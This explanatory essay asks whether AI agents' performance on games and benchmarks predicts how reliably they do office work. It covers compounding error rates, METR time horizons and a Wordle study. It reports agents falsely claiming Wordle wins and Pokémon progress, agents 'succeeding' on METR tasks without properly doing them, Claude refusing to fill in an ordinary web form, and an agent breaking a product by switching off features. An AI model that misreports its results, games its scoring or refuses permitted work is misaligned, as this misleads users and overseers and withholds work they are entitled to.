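AI companies can already train models on common office tasks before customers use them. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this undermines predictions of imminent AGI, because people don't need special training on every piece of software they might use. But a customer may not care, as long as the model can use the customer's software. Training in advance works well for Excel, which millions of people use, but badly for the preferences of one client, who may have sent only a few dozen emails.

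As Patel himself points out, a system that did learn on the job would have a large advantage over a person because it could share what one copy learned with all the others.

### How 2026 systems stand

Forecasts for learning on the job differ widely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought it needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the AGI definition, gave a 50% chance that a system would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any office role.

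Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic so far. The best agents started to benefit from their own notes in Epoch's board game, but only over a few playthroughs. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which tests agents on realistic work alongside people, still described learning across tasks as "a key challenge for current agent harnesses".

Most tests can't detect this kind of learning. *MetaClaw* (2026) points out that existing agent benchmarks treat each task as separate, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent would do better in its sixth month than in its first. Its test simulates 44 workdays during which the rules change in response to users' feedback. An agent with a note like the one about Leeds would have to notice when the note went out of date.

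A fair test also has to separate what the agent learns during the test from what the model could already do. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives an agent 100 related tasks in order, lets it revise its own skill files after each one, and compares its results with those from doing the same tasks independently. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives each set of tasks a hidden pattern that the model couldn't have known from training. By November, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) was applying a similar test to machine-learning research, measuring whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

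### Which office jobs suffer most?

As a rough rule, weak long-term memory shouldn't matter much for a task that a competent temp could do on their first morning, given the instructions and the files. Examples include checking expense claims against a written policy, translating a manual with an agreed glossary, and fixing a software bug that comes with good tests. An agent may still do these tasks badly for other reasons.

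Weak long-term memory matters most in jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge. An executive assistant learns which meetings the boss will happily move and which ones only look unimportant. An account manager may remember that a client had a bad experience with a supplier two years ago and doesn't want it mentioned again. If nobody wrote this down, an agent can't find it with a longer context window or better search. It would have to be present when people mention such things and recognise that they will matter later.

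Long client histories are somewhat easier if the records are good. A lawyer's file might contain thousands of emails, one of which changed the terms of a contract. An agent can search them much faster than a person, but it needs a reason to look for a change, while a lawyer who has worked with the client for years may remember that there was one.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A temp could match most of a company's invoices and ask an experienced colleague about the odd ones. An agent could do the same and save the company a lot of time if it can tell which invoices are odd, but it wouldn't have known to ask about Harlow's.

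## Why can an agent that does each step well still fail a long task?

Even an agent with perfect notes is more likely to fail a long job than a short one, because it has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. It will finish a ten-step job 90% of the time, but a hundred-step job only 37% of the time.

If p is the chance of getting a step right, and the steps don't affect each other, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is:

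chance of success = pⁿ

The same formula gives the number of steps the agent can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p. That is about 34 steps at 98% success per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of job the agent can complete half the time, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation in 2023 to argue that language models were "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. If small gains in accuracy let models complete much longer tasks, progress can seem to be slowing on tests of short questions while AI's practical value is still growing fast.

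The formula only applies when one mistake spoils everything after it. If an agent matches 100 unrelated invoices with 99% accuracy, about 99 will be right, which may be good enough. But if it builds a financial forecast in which each sheet uses numbers from the one before, one wrong exchange rate on the first sheet makes every later sheet wrong.

### Catching mistakes

The formula also assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. Let r be the share of mistakes that it catches and fixes. A step now leaves a lasting mistake only if the agent gets it wrong and then misses the error, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). For an agent that gets 98% of steps right, the results over 100 steps are:

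| Share of mistakes fixed | Lasting mistakes per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| Half | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 98% |

An agent that fixes half of its mistakes does as well as one that makes half as many and fixes none, so noticing errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

Claude would have had almost no chance of success in its Pokémon runs if it couldn't recover from mistakes. Opus 4.5 took about 230,000 steps. Even if it had made an average of only one mistake per 10,000 steps, its chance of making none would have been about one in ten billion. It actually made thousands, but nearly all of them only slowed it down, because the game lets a player walk back and try again.

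How many mistakes an agent can fix depends partly on the task. A wrongly matched invoice looks just like a correctly matched one, so r could be close to zero even for an agent that is otherwise very accurate. Other mistakes are obvious but permanent, such as an email sent to the wrong client.

A second model that checks the work can raise r, but it helps less if it shares the first model's misunderstandings, as Claude's critic did in Mt. Moon. It can also make things worse by rejecting correct steps.

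### A very long sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes at a constant rate. They wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 and then to 25.

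The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, instructed to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. The growing amount of text alone could have caused this, so the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Some much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did.

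Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to continue a text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may be why.

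In another test, the models received many words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If mistakes came at a constant rate and none were fixed, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake per 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. Both would score above 99.8% on a test of single additions, even though GPT-5 can manage a list about eighteen times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

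These models are now at least a year old, and any of them could have done the sum perfectly by writing a short program. Sinha and colleagues answer that much real work consists of steps that are hard to program. They treat success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real work. They also found self-conditioning in agents doing simulated household chores and online shopping, so it isn't limited to arithmetic.

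### Time horizons

The steps in a real job are hard to count, so METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

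To calculate them, METR first times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has agents try the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it may need far less time than a person to do them.

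Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours but, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, then corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated 50% horizon depends on the few it fails. As of October 2026, Metavert listed no horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

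*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold a year before that. If agents failed at a constant rate, a horizon ten times as long would mean a tenth as many lasting mistakes per hour of work. However, the tasks all involve software, which AI companies have worked especially hard on.

### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

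The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. On this view, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes instead of steps. It predicts that an agent with a 50% horizon of H has a chance of 0.5 to the power t ÷ H of finishing a task of length t. That chance is 80% when t = 0.32 × H, so every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

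Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this prediction. Its 50% horizon, as first published in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The measured value was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. The model failed more of the short tasks and completed more of the very long ones than a constant failure rate predicts.

The most likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on one kind of task and 24 hours on another, and its failure rate is constant over time within each kind. If a test mixes the two kinds equally, the agent's overall 50% horizon will be about 2 hours 4 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.17, compared with 0.32 for each kind separately.

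Self-conditioning, in which mistakes make further mistakes more likely, can't explain the low ratio. It would keep success high on short tasks and then make it drop quickly, which would push the ratio above 0.32. Any such effect in Opus 4.5 must have been smaller than the effect of differences between tasks.

Errors in the measurements may explain some of the gap. Metavert reports that METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the agent had scored without properly doing the task. False successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the ratio. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also pointed to a METR researcher who thought noise had inflated the 50% horizons of several recent models.

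Other commenters there thought the 80% horizon had started to grow more slowly than the 50% one, though they had only a few data points. Metavert says METR has found the two trends to be very similar. If so, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is growing about as fast as the length they complete half the time, but it is still much shorter.

An employer will usually care more about the 80% horizon, and even 80% is too low for many jobs. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to a 95% success rate gives a horizon of about two minutes, compared with 21 minutes under a constant failure rate, though the exact number is unreliable after such a long extrapolation. As one forum commenter argued, high reliability matters most when failures do serious damage or are hard for the user to spot. Both problems are fairly manageable in software, because programmers have tests and backups.

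The low ratio is partly good news for the employer, though, if it comes from differences between tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, an employer who could tell them apart could give the agent tasks of the easier kind that are more than seven hours long and still expect it to succeed 80% of the time. But it is hard to tell which kind a new task is before the agent fails at it.

### Playing Slay the Spire too safely

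An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. Sinha and colleagues use "planning" for choosing the steps and "execution" for carrying them out. Their addition task tested only execution, because they told the model which word's number to add next.

Slay the Spire tests both. The player climbs through about 50 floors of fights while adding cards to a deck, and one death ends the game. In October 2026, Scott Lowe and Sander Keemink published SpireBench, which tested 20 language models on the complete original game at Ascension 20, its highest difficulty. According to the summary in *AlphaDefect*, the best models matched the average human player but were far behind experts.

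Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, evidently reported on the same study. The models included GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. According to the Japanese headline, the models struggled badly in the second half of the game and died because they played too safely.

A player can lose by being too cautious. At a rest site, for example, the player can either recover health or permanently improve a card. Recovering health makes the next fight safer, but a player who does it every time will reach the last boss with a weak deck. Fighting an elite, a stronger enemy, is dangerous but earns a relic that helps for the rest of the game. *AlphaDefect* explains that the final bosses have so much health that a winning deck must do more and more damage as the fight goes on, and that such a deck is often very different from one that does well early in the game.

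Grading each choice by whether the character survives the next fight might give a cautious player nearly full marks. The high per-step success rate, p, would predict success in a game the player was already losing.

Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of the defeats. 8e9f reported in *Amber Eye* that the specialised engine won 90 of 100 games at this difficulty with one character, so most such games can be won. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that language models' win rate on SpireClimb falls from over 90% at the easiest setting to at most 20% at the hardest. Top human players win at least 80% of games at the hardest setting, according to *AlphaDefect*. The hardest games aren't many times longer than the easiest, so most of the drop in the models' win rate must come from having less room for error.

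Epoch AI found that agents rushed at objectives in Earthborne Rangers, so they aren't cautious in every game. In both games, the agents may misjudge how much a choice now will hurt or help them later.

But losing late doesn't prove that the early planning was bad. AlphaDefect, the specialised program for the sequel, also suffers about half or more of its defeats in the last two fights, because those fights are the hardest. To test whether weak decks caused these defeats, its developers took 241 of the lost games and replayed the two fights from the start with new random draws. AlphaDefect won both fights in 41% of the replays, and a solver that could see the coming draws won both in 79%. So most of the decks were good enough to win, at least for a player who knew the coming draws. The developers also tried five ways of improving how the program built its decks, and none of them helped.

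The same test would work for a language model. If a strong program took over the model's deck before the last boss and usually won, the model's main problem would be how it fights. If the program usually lost too, the deck would be a more likely cause of the model's losses.

Planning and execution can't always be separated neatly, because a plan that is good for an expert may be bad for a player who can't carry it out. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) let one program build the decks and another play the fights. They found that each program's decks suited its own way of fighting.

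An agent doing office work can be too careful in similar ways. Suppose it manages a department's budget and settles each complaint about overspending by moving a little money out of the reserve. Each transfer solves the immediate problem and is easy to justify, but together they use up the reserve, so the department can't pay for repairs when the heating fails in November.

### Why demonstrations mislead

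A company showing off an agent will naturally choose a run that went well. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The video of that success looks the same as one from an agent that always succeeds. Anthropic published a time-lapse of Fable 5 finishing Pokémon but didn't say how many attempts there had been, so we can't tell from the video how reliably it finishes the game.

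Demonstrations are also short, and so are most tests. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 163 benchmarks that involve a series of decisions. Tasks on websites and in software typically took fewer than 50 steps, and only four benchmarks reached 100,000. The researchers designed their own benchmark to run for up to 100,000 steps, but stopped its games after 1,000 to save money. Some tests are deliberately long, such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, but they are expensive to repeat.

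A little human help can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets 98% of steps right makes two mistakes in 100 steps on average. Working alone, it will finish only the 13% of runs in which it makes no mistakes. If someone watches and corrects its mistakes, it will finish every time, and two small corrections will hardly seem worth mentioning.

Failures that nobody notices are the hardest to count. Models have claimed to win games of Wordle that they had lost, which is easy to check, but most office work doesn't come with an answer to check against. In an informal note published by METR (2026), a researcher who had scored a piece of Slay the Spire software made by a model looked at it more closely months later and found moderate problems that might take an experienced player to notice. The researcher's impression was that models often produce work that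 looks good at first but worse the more closely one examines it, whereas a first look at a person's work is a much better guide to its quality.

Suppose an agent matches 500 invoices and gets 99% of them right. Its spreadsheet looks tidy but contains five mistakes. To find them, someone would have to check all 500 matches, which would use up much of the time the agent saved. If the agent had marked 20 matches as doubtful, and four of the five mistakes were among them, a person could correct those four by checking only 20 matches, leaving one mistake in the accounts.

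## Why might skill at games carry over to office work, and why might it not?

In the winter of 2024–25, an agent built on Claude failed to solve 46 of 63 Wordle puzzles and wrongly reported winning 42 of those 46. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, used this and similar results to judge whether agents were ready for real jobs. Both work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Central bank staff have to notice when they don't know enough, look for better evidence and change course after a mistake, for example when inflation jumped in 2021. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that agents were still some way from replacing people who make such decisions, but thought they would be useful sooner as co-pilots helping staff.

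Few people argue so directly from game scores to jobs, and some steps of the argument are much stronger than others.

### Sixty-three games of Wordle

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, each letter's tile turns green if the letter is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere, and grey if it isn't in the word. Perez-Cruz and Shin had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play it with Computer Use, which looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. They started it with a single prompt and stepped in only to recentre the screen.

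The agent got to the game without much trouble. It accepted the privacy settings, closed the instructions and clicked again when a click didn't register. But it often misread the colours of the tiles, and it didn't delete guesses that the game had rejected. On 29 December it tried WALK, which is too short, and then started typing MASH without clearing it. The board now showed WALKM, so the game ignored the rest of MASH and the agent's next guesses, DASH, MATCH and HAPPY. The agent then announced that it had won with HAPPY.

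To find the cause of the problem, Perez-Cruz and Shin gave the same 63 puzzles to the ordinary chat version of Claude and to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These models only had to suggest words. After each guess, they received a picture of the board without the rest of the screen.

| Result | Claude using the computer | Claude in a chat | o1 in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 17 | 34 | 50 |
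| Failed but claimed a win | 42 | 16 | 5 |
| Ran out of guesses and claimed no win | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gave up or blamed the feedback | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The chat version of Claude solved twice as many puzzles as the agent, though it also had more detailed instructions. o1 did better still when it received accurate feedback instead of pictures. Perez-Cruz and Shin judged o1 comparable to a skilled human player. In one game, too many words fitted the letters it had, so it used a guess on a word that would narrow them down, a strategy that people usually take time to learn.

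When given the puzzles as pictures, o1 misread fewer than 2% of the tiles but failed about 20% of the puzzles. Small errors add up, as they do in longer tasks. Four guesses contain 20 tiles, so a model that misreads 1% of tiles has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong.

### Two quizzes and a web form

The agent did better at the Face Quiz, which shows 52 photographs of people in the news. It named 37 of them, including six after asking for a hint, and used the buttons almost perfectly. Some of its mistakes were understandable because its training data ended in April 2023. For example, it mistook Tim Walz, who ran for US vice-president in 2024, for the actor Jon Voight. It also mistook Denzel Washington for Idris Elba, which the training cutoff does not explain.

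In Flashback, a history quiz, the player places events on a timeline. The agent played twice and always knew where each event belonged. But once the timeline held more than three or four events, it put each new one too low and earned only one point, for being close. In the first game it took the single point to mean it was right, and later reported 20 points and no errors when it had 16 points. In the second game it understood that one point meant a misplaced event, but it kept misplacing them.

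Perez-Cruz and Shin also tried something closer to office work, a short test in a Google form. Claude refused to fill it in because such forms are meant for humans, so they used OpenAI's agent, Operator. In an earlier test on a copy of Wordle, Operator had kept clicking on the wrong letters and once gave up after 17 minutes and four words. It filled in the form with little difficulty, but several of its answers were wrong, including the solution to a simple equation and a count of the letter A.

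An employer who had watched Operator play Wordle would have expected it to struggle with the mouse and keyboard on the form, but it mostly had trouble answering the questions. Perez-Cruz and Shin suspected that it had practised on Google forms in training but had never seen a Wordle board.

### From Wordle to a central bank

Perez-Cruz and Shin's most convincing point is that an agent can be good at the hardest part of a task and still fail to finish it. We can use an exam to measure what a student knows because we can assume that the student can read the question and find the answer box. o1, however, could plan its guesses like a skilled player and still lose because it misread a tile. Perez-Cruz and Shin compare this to self-driving cars, which seemed close a decade earlier but first had to become very reliable at routine tasks and cope with many rare situations.

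The false wins are also a fair warning about work, where a false claim of success is often harder to spot than in Wordle.

Their explanation for the false wins is less convincing. They say that agents lack the self-awareness to recognise their mistakes, but an agent that sees a grey tile as green can't tell that it has lost, and Claude did notice many of its failed clicks. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chat version had a clearer picture and still claimed a win in 55% of the puzzles it failed, compared with 91% for the computer-using agent. The figure for o1 was 38%, but o1 failed only 13 times. In seven of its other failures, o1 complained that the feedback was wrong and never checked whether it had misread the picture.

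A company could try to fix this by having one model read the screen and another do the reasoning. Perez-Cruz and Shin considered a similar proposal, in which a "gatekeeper" model sends each task to a specialist. They replied that the gatekeeper would still have to judge whether the specialists' answers were right.

The weakest step is the inference from these games to office work in general. The study mainly tested one agent on games from one newspaper, and the form was the only office work it measured, so it gave little basis for predicting how long agents would remain co-pilots. Perez-Cruz and Shin themselves thought that a later version of Claude might play Wordle flawlessly if it received accurate feedback.

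Agents have become much better at using a screen since then. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game from screenshots in June 2026. VICE's *GPT-6 Astra Can Build Video Games Fast, but They Look Awfully Familiar* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and Unreal Engine, professional programs for making 3D graphics and games. VICE thought the games were poor copies of existing ones. Building even a crude 3D scene with a mouse takes far more control than entering a five-letter word, but Astra may not have used the mouse, since both programs also accept scripts.

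We can't tell from either example whether agents still claim wins they haven't earned. This could easily be tested by giving a current agent 63 new Wordle puzzles and counting how often it falsely claims to have won.

### Demands that games and jobs share

Neubig argued for testing agents on Pokémon because the game tracks their decisions over a long period, and users' tasks increasingly require decisions over long periods too. To finish either kind of task, an agent has to remember its goal after its context window has filled up, notice when a plan isn't working, and recognise when it has finished.

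The Wordle study gives this argument some support, because Claude models falsely reported success in both Wordle and Pokémon. One announced a Wordle win with a word that wasn't on the board, and another recorded that it had got through Mt. Moon in Pokémon when it hadn't. Since the games are very different and the models are related, the cause is more likely to lie in the models than in either game. We should then expect the same mistake in office work, at least until a newer model stops making it.

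Hershey, whose job at Anthropic includes helping customers use Claude, told the Wall Street Journal that he often passes on lessons from the Pokémon stream. He learned from the stream how to build a better harness, including a memory system for important information. If a similar memory system helps customers, agents probably have similar trouble with memory in games and in customers' work.

But in this case it is the engineer's skill that carries over. Hershey's experience doesn't show that a model that gets further in Pokémon will do better work for his customers. It does give an employer a reason to look at why an agent failed, because a failure caused by lost notes is likely to recur at work, while one caused by confusing a potted plant with the stairs probably won't.

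### Learning a game as practice for learning a job

Epoch AI studied a game for a different reason. It considers learning to play a game a reasonable proxy for learning a job, because both involve figuring out something unfamiliar from scratch. An agent that could do this might start out bad at a job but become good at it.

The argument depends on the choice of game. Epoch wanted one obscure enough that models wouldn't know it from training, and hard enough that they would start out weak. It also wanted a fairly long game that required both overall strategy and good decisions each turn. It preferred a text-based game so that poor vision wouldn't be the main reason for failure. Earthborne Rangers met these conditions. If an agent can read every card and still doesn't improve after 30 playthroughs, it probably has trouble learning.

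A job can be harder to learn than a board game. Earthborne Rangers has a rulebook and a score, whereas a new payroll clerk may find that the written procedure is out of date and get no feedback on the first month's work. An agent that learns the game may therefore still fail to learn the job. But an agent at work could ask a colleague for help, as the clerk can, so one that fails to learn alone from its own notes might do better in an office.

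Epoch's explanation for the early failures also limits what they imply about office work. Epoch thought focused training could plausibly improve play, and that AI companies probably hadn't prioritized it. Companies have much stronger reasons to train models for payroll. An agent might therefore run an ordinary payroll very well but be unable to learn a procedure that only one firm uses. Epoch later found that some agents improve with practice, so this weakness seems less likely to be permanent.

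### Games as a sample of general ability

Success at a task is better evidence of general ability when the model wasn't trained for that task. This gives games an advantage over office work as a test, because companies have good reason to train models on thousands of spreadsheets but little commercial reason to train them on obscure games.

People made this argument long before language models could play games. In 2015, Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed testing AI on a varied set of video games unknown to the developers in advance, giving the program only the information a human player gets. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) called this kind of general game playing the ideal testbed for AGI research. *AI GameStore* (2026) makes a similar case for testing today's models on unfamiliar games designed for people.

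*From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) stated the hope behind such tests, that a method able to learn any game quickly will eventually learn other tasks quickly too. Its example of another task was a robot handling objects. Office work is further from games than that, because it involves other people and changing goals.

All these proposals call for many games, and Pokémon is only one. It was also not a random choice. Jonathan Verron, who built the GPT stream, told the Wall Street Journal that he had tried to think of other games but hadn't found as good an example. Even success at a hundred games would mainly show that an agent can learn new games. That would be some evidence of a broader ability, but it wouldn't test whether the agent can run a payroll or deal with an unhappy client.

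### Togelius's critique

Togelius still thinks games are a good way to test AI, and he thinks language models do terribly at them. After he updated a seven-year-old game benchmark for language models, his verdict was "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them," as quoted in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

He and his colleagues gave their reasons in a 2026 paper, which NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman players, but they may need millions or billions of practice games, and even moving or recolouring objects on the screen can make the players useless. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, are more general, but they need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide.

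Language models learned mostly from text and have seen few long sequences of game situations and actions. They also have no good way to build up and refine what they learn while playing. When they do well at a famous game, they have often relied heavily on software made for that game. In games they haven't seen, they face "almost certain failure", according to a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

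Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an agent would have to win the top 100 games on Steam, an online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The agent could have no earlier training on those games and could play for only about as long as a person would need. They wrote that nobody was close to passing this test or even seriously trying. NYU Tandon summarized their view as being that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world.

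The claim of almost certain failure was consistent with the first ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026. It no longer holds for small puzzle games after GPT-6 Astra's results in September. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that uses Gemini, had also made some progress in 3D games it wasn't trained on. The proposed test is much harder than either of these, because commercial games vary far more and can take tens of hours to learn.

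A separate problem with the conclusion about the real world is that it treats a video game as an easier version of real life. That is usually true for a person, but Togelius and his colleagues also point out that designers fit their games to human intuition and common sense. A human player has spent years handling objects and already knows what it means to jump. A model that learned from text doesn't have this advantage, though it may have one in contract law, where most of the material is text. Someone who judged the model by its failure at a platform game could therefore badly underestimate how useful it would be to a lawyer.

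Togelius's account of programming also weakens the link between games and work. He and his colleagues regard coding as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, and say models have mastered it through extensive training. If they are right, companies could train models to do many office tasks without producing one that can learn a new video game. Togelius wouldn't call such a model AGI, but employers might still pay for it.

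### Clear goals and second chances

A Pokémon player knows that the aim is to win badges, and learns within minutes whether a battle went well. At work, instructions leave out much of what the boss wants. Willison relayed an account from a developer named Jacob, whose team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. Astra turned off the insecure features, with a note to turn them on again later, and everything in the product stopped working. An employee would have understood without being told that customers still needed to use it.

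Success at a game with a clear goal can overstate how well an agent will do when part of the job is working out the goal. But some games also leave the goal, or progress towards it, unclear. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't explain what counts as winning, and in Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mistook a setback for progress. And some office tasks have an obvious test of success, such as whether two totals agree.

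Agents can also do good work towards a vague goal if someone tells them how they are doing. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game "a LOT more fun". He thought it succeeded, and he enjoyed four of the games he had made this way without looking at the code. He hadn't expected models to be able to design fun games. But Willison judged the fun himself by playing the games, and an office worker who has to give that kind of feedback on every document will save less time.

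Pokémon also lets a player who blacks out keep the team's experience and try again as often as necessary. With unlimited retries, an agent that has a 50% chance of winning each of the eight gym battles would eventually win them all, after about 16 attempts on average. If it had only one attempt at each, it would win all eight about 0.4% of the time.

An agent can fail repeatedly in Pokémon and still finish the game, so finishing it overstates how well the agent will do at work where the first attempt counts, such as paying suppliers. Employers can reduce the harm from mistakes, though, by having the agent edit copies of files, save its emails as drafts and ask for approval before it pays anyone. Some games also leave less room for mistakes than Pokémon. One death ends a game of Slay the Spire, so a win there is better evidence that an agent can avoid serious mistakes.

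### Walkthroughs, textbooks and poor vision

Because a model's training data includes Pokémon walkthroughs, its success at the game overstates how well it would handle a job that nobody has written about. But people have written about most jobs, and a model that has read Pokémon guides has also read accounting textbooks and Excel manuals. An employer has no reason to mind that the model learned from them. Comparing the game to office work is misleading mainly when the work depends on a firm's own customs, which the model can't have read about.

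Because the models have read the guides, their failures are also harder to blame on ignorance of the game. Claude knew the rules of Wordle, so misunderstanding them doesn't explain why it failed 46 puzzles. Opus 4.5 knew that it needed Cut to enter the Celadon City gym, but that didn't help it find the tree it had to cut. An agent could likewise know the correct accounting procedure and make similar mistakes in applying it.

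Poor vision makes a model do worse at games than its ability with text would suggest. For example, o1 failed at Wordle because it misread colours. An agent that works with emails and database records may rarely have this problem. It will be more common in work with scanned receipts and charts, although newer models interpret images much better.

Models also do badly at some games without pictures. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark that Togelius helped to develop, presents more than 100 games as text. His blunt verdict is probably based on this benchmark, and if so, poor vision can't be the only reason for that verdict. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found clear progress in games written as formal logic, but models still sometimes made up rules. A model that makes up a rule in a logic game might also make one up when it applies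 a company's expenses policy.

### Strong in Claude Code, weak in Pokémon

Opus 4.5 was struggling to find a tree in Pokémon at the same time as programmers were starting to rely on it in Claude Code. Willison says coding agents became dependable everyday tools in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were released. Anyone who judged Opus 4.5 by its Pokémon stream would have badly underestimated its programming ability.

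The contrast is even sharper for the next model, Opus 4.6. In early 2026, a METR researcher considered asking a model to recreate Slay the Spire and Balatro, a card game based on poker. The researcher guessed that this would take an experienced software engineer a few months and thought it was far beyond current AI. As a test, the researcher asked Opus 4.6 for simpler versions that ran as text in a terminal, and was surprised when it produced rough but mostly playable versions of both. At about that time, the same model was stuck in a Pokémon cave because it couldn't find a switch on the floor.

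Training probably explains much of the difference. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize said that companies had trained their models extremely heavily for coding. He thought this made the models superb in Claude Code but much less capable on unfamiliar tasks. The METR tasks also suited a language model well, because both card games are turn-based and have detailed wikis, and the model could write them without seeing anything.

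If companies train models for office work as heavily as they have for coding, agents will continue to do the tasks covered by that training better than their failures at games suggest. But most jobs also include problems the training won't cover, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through the year or two departments using the same code for different expenses. The Pokémon failures may be a better guide to how an agent would handle these.

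People also help coding agents much more than anyone helped Claude in Pokémon. One programmer who compared the two said that Opus 4.5 could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with some human feedback and review. On the stream, nobody told Claude that it had just walked past the tree. The contrast is partly that Claude had a supervisor in one case and not in the other, and programmers may have been correcting the same weaknesses that left it stuck in the game.

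Researchers could test how much supervision matters by giving the Pokémon agent one hint an hour and leaving the coding agent alone for a week. If the Pokémon agent did well and the coding agent got stuck, supervision would explain much of the difference in their performance, and a company should be wary of letting an agent process invoices unsupervised. If the coding agent still did well, the Pokémon failures would mainly suggest that agents may struggle with unfamiliar work.

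## How well do agents do office work itself?

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on one test of office work and 4% on another. In both tests, human experts compared the AI's work with a professional's. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute the gap mainly to the kind of work. The first test is mostly research and writing, while the second includes many videos, designs and 3D models that take a person days to make. The tests also define success differently, which matters just as much when comparing scores.

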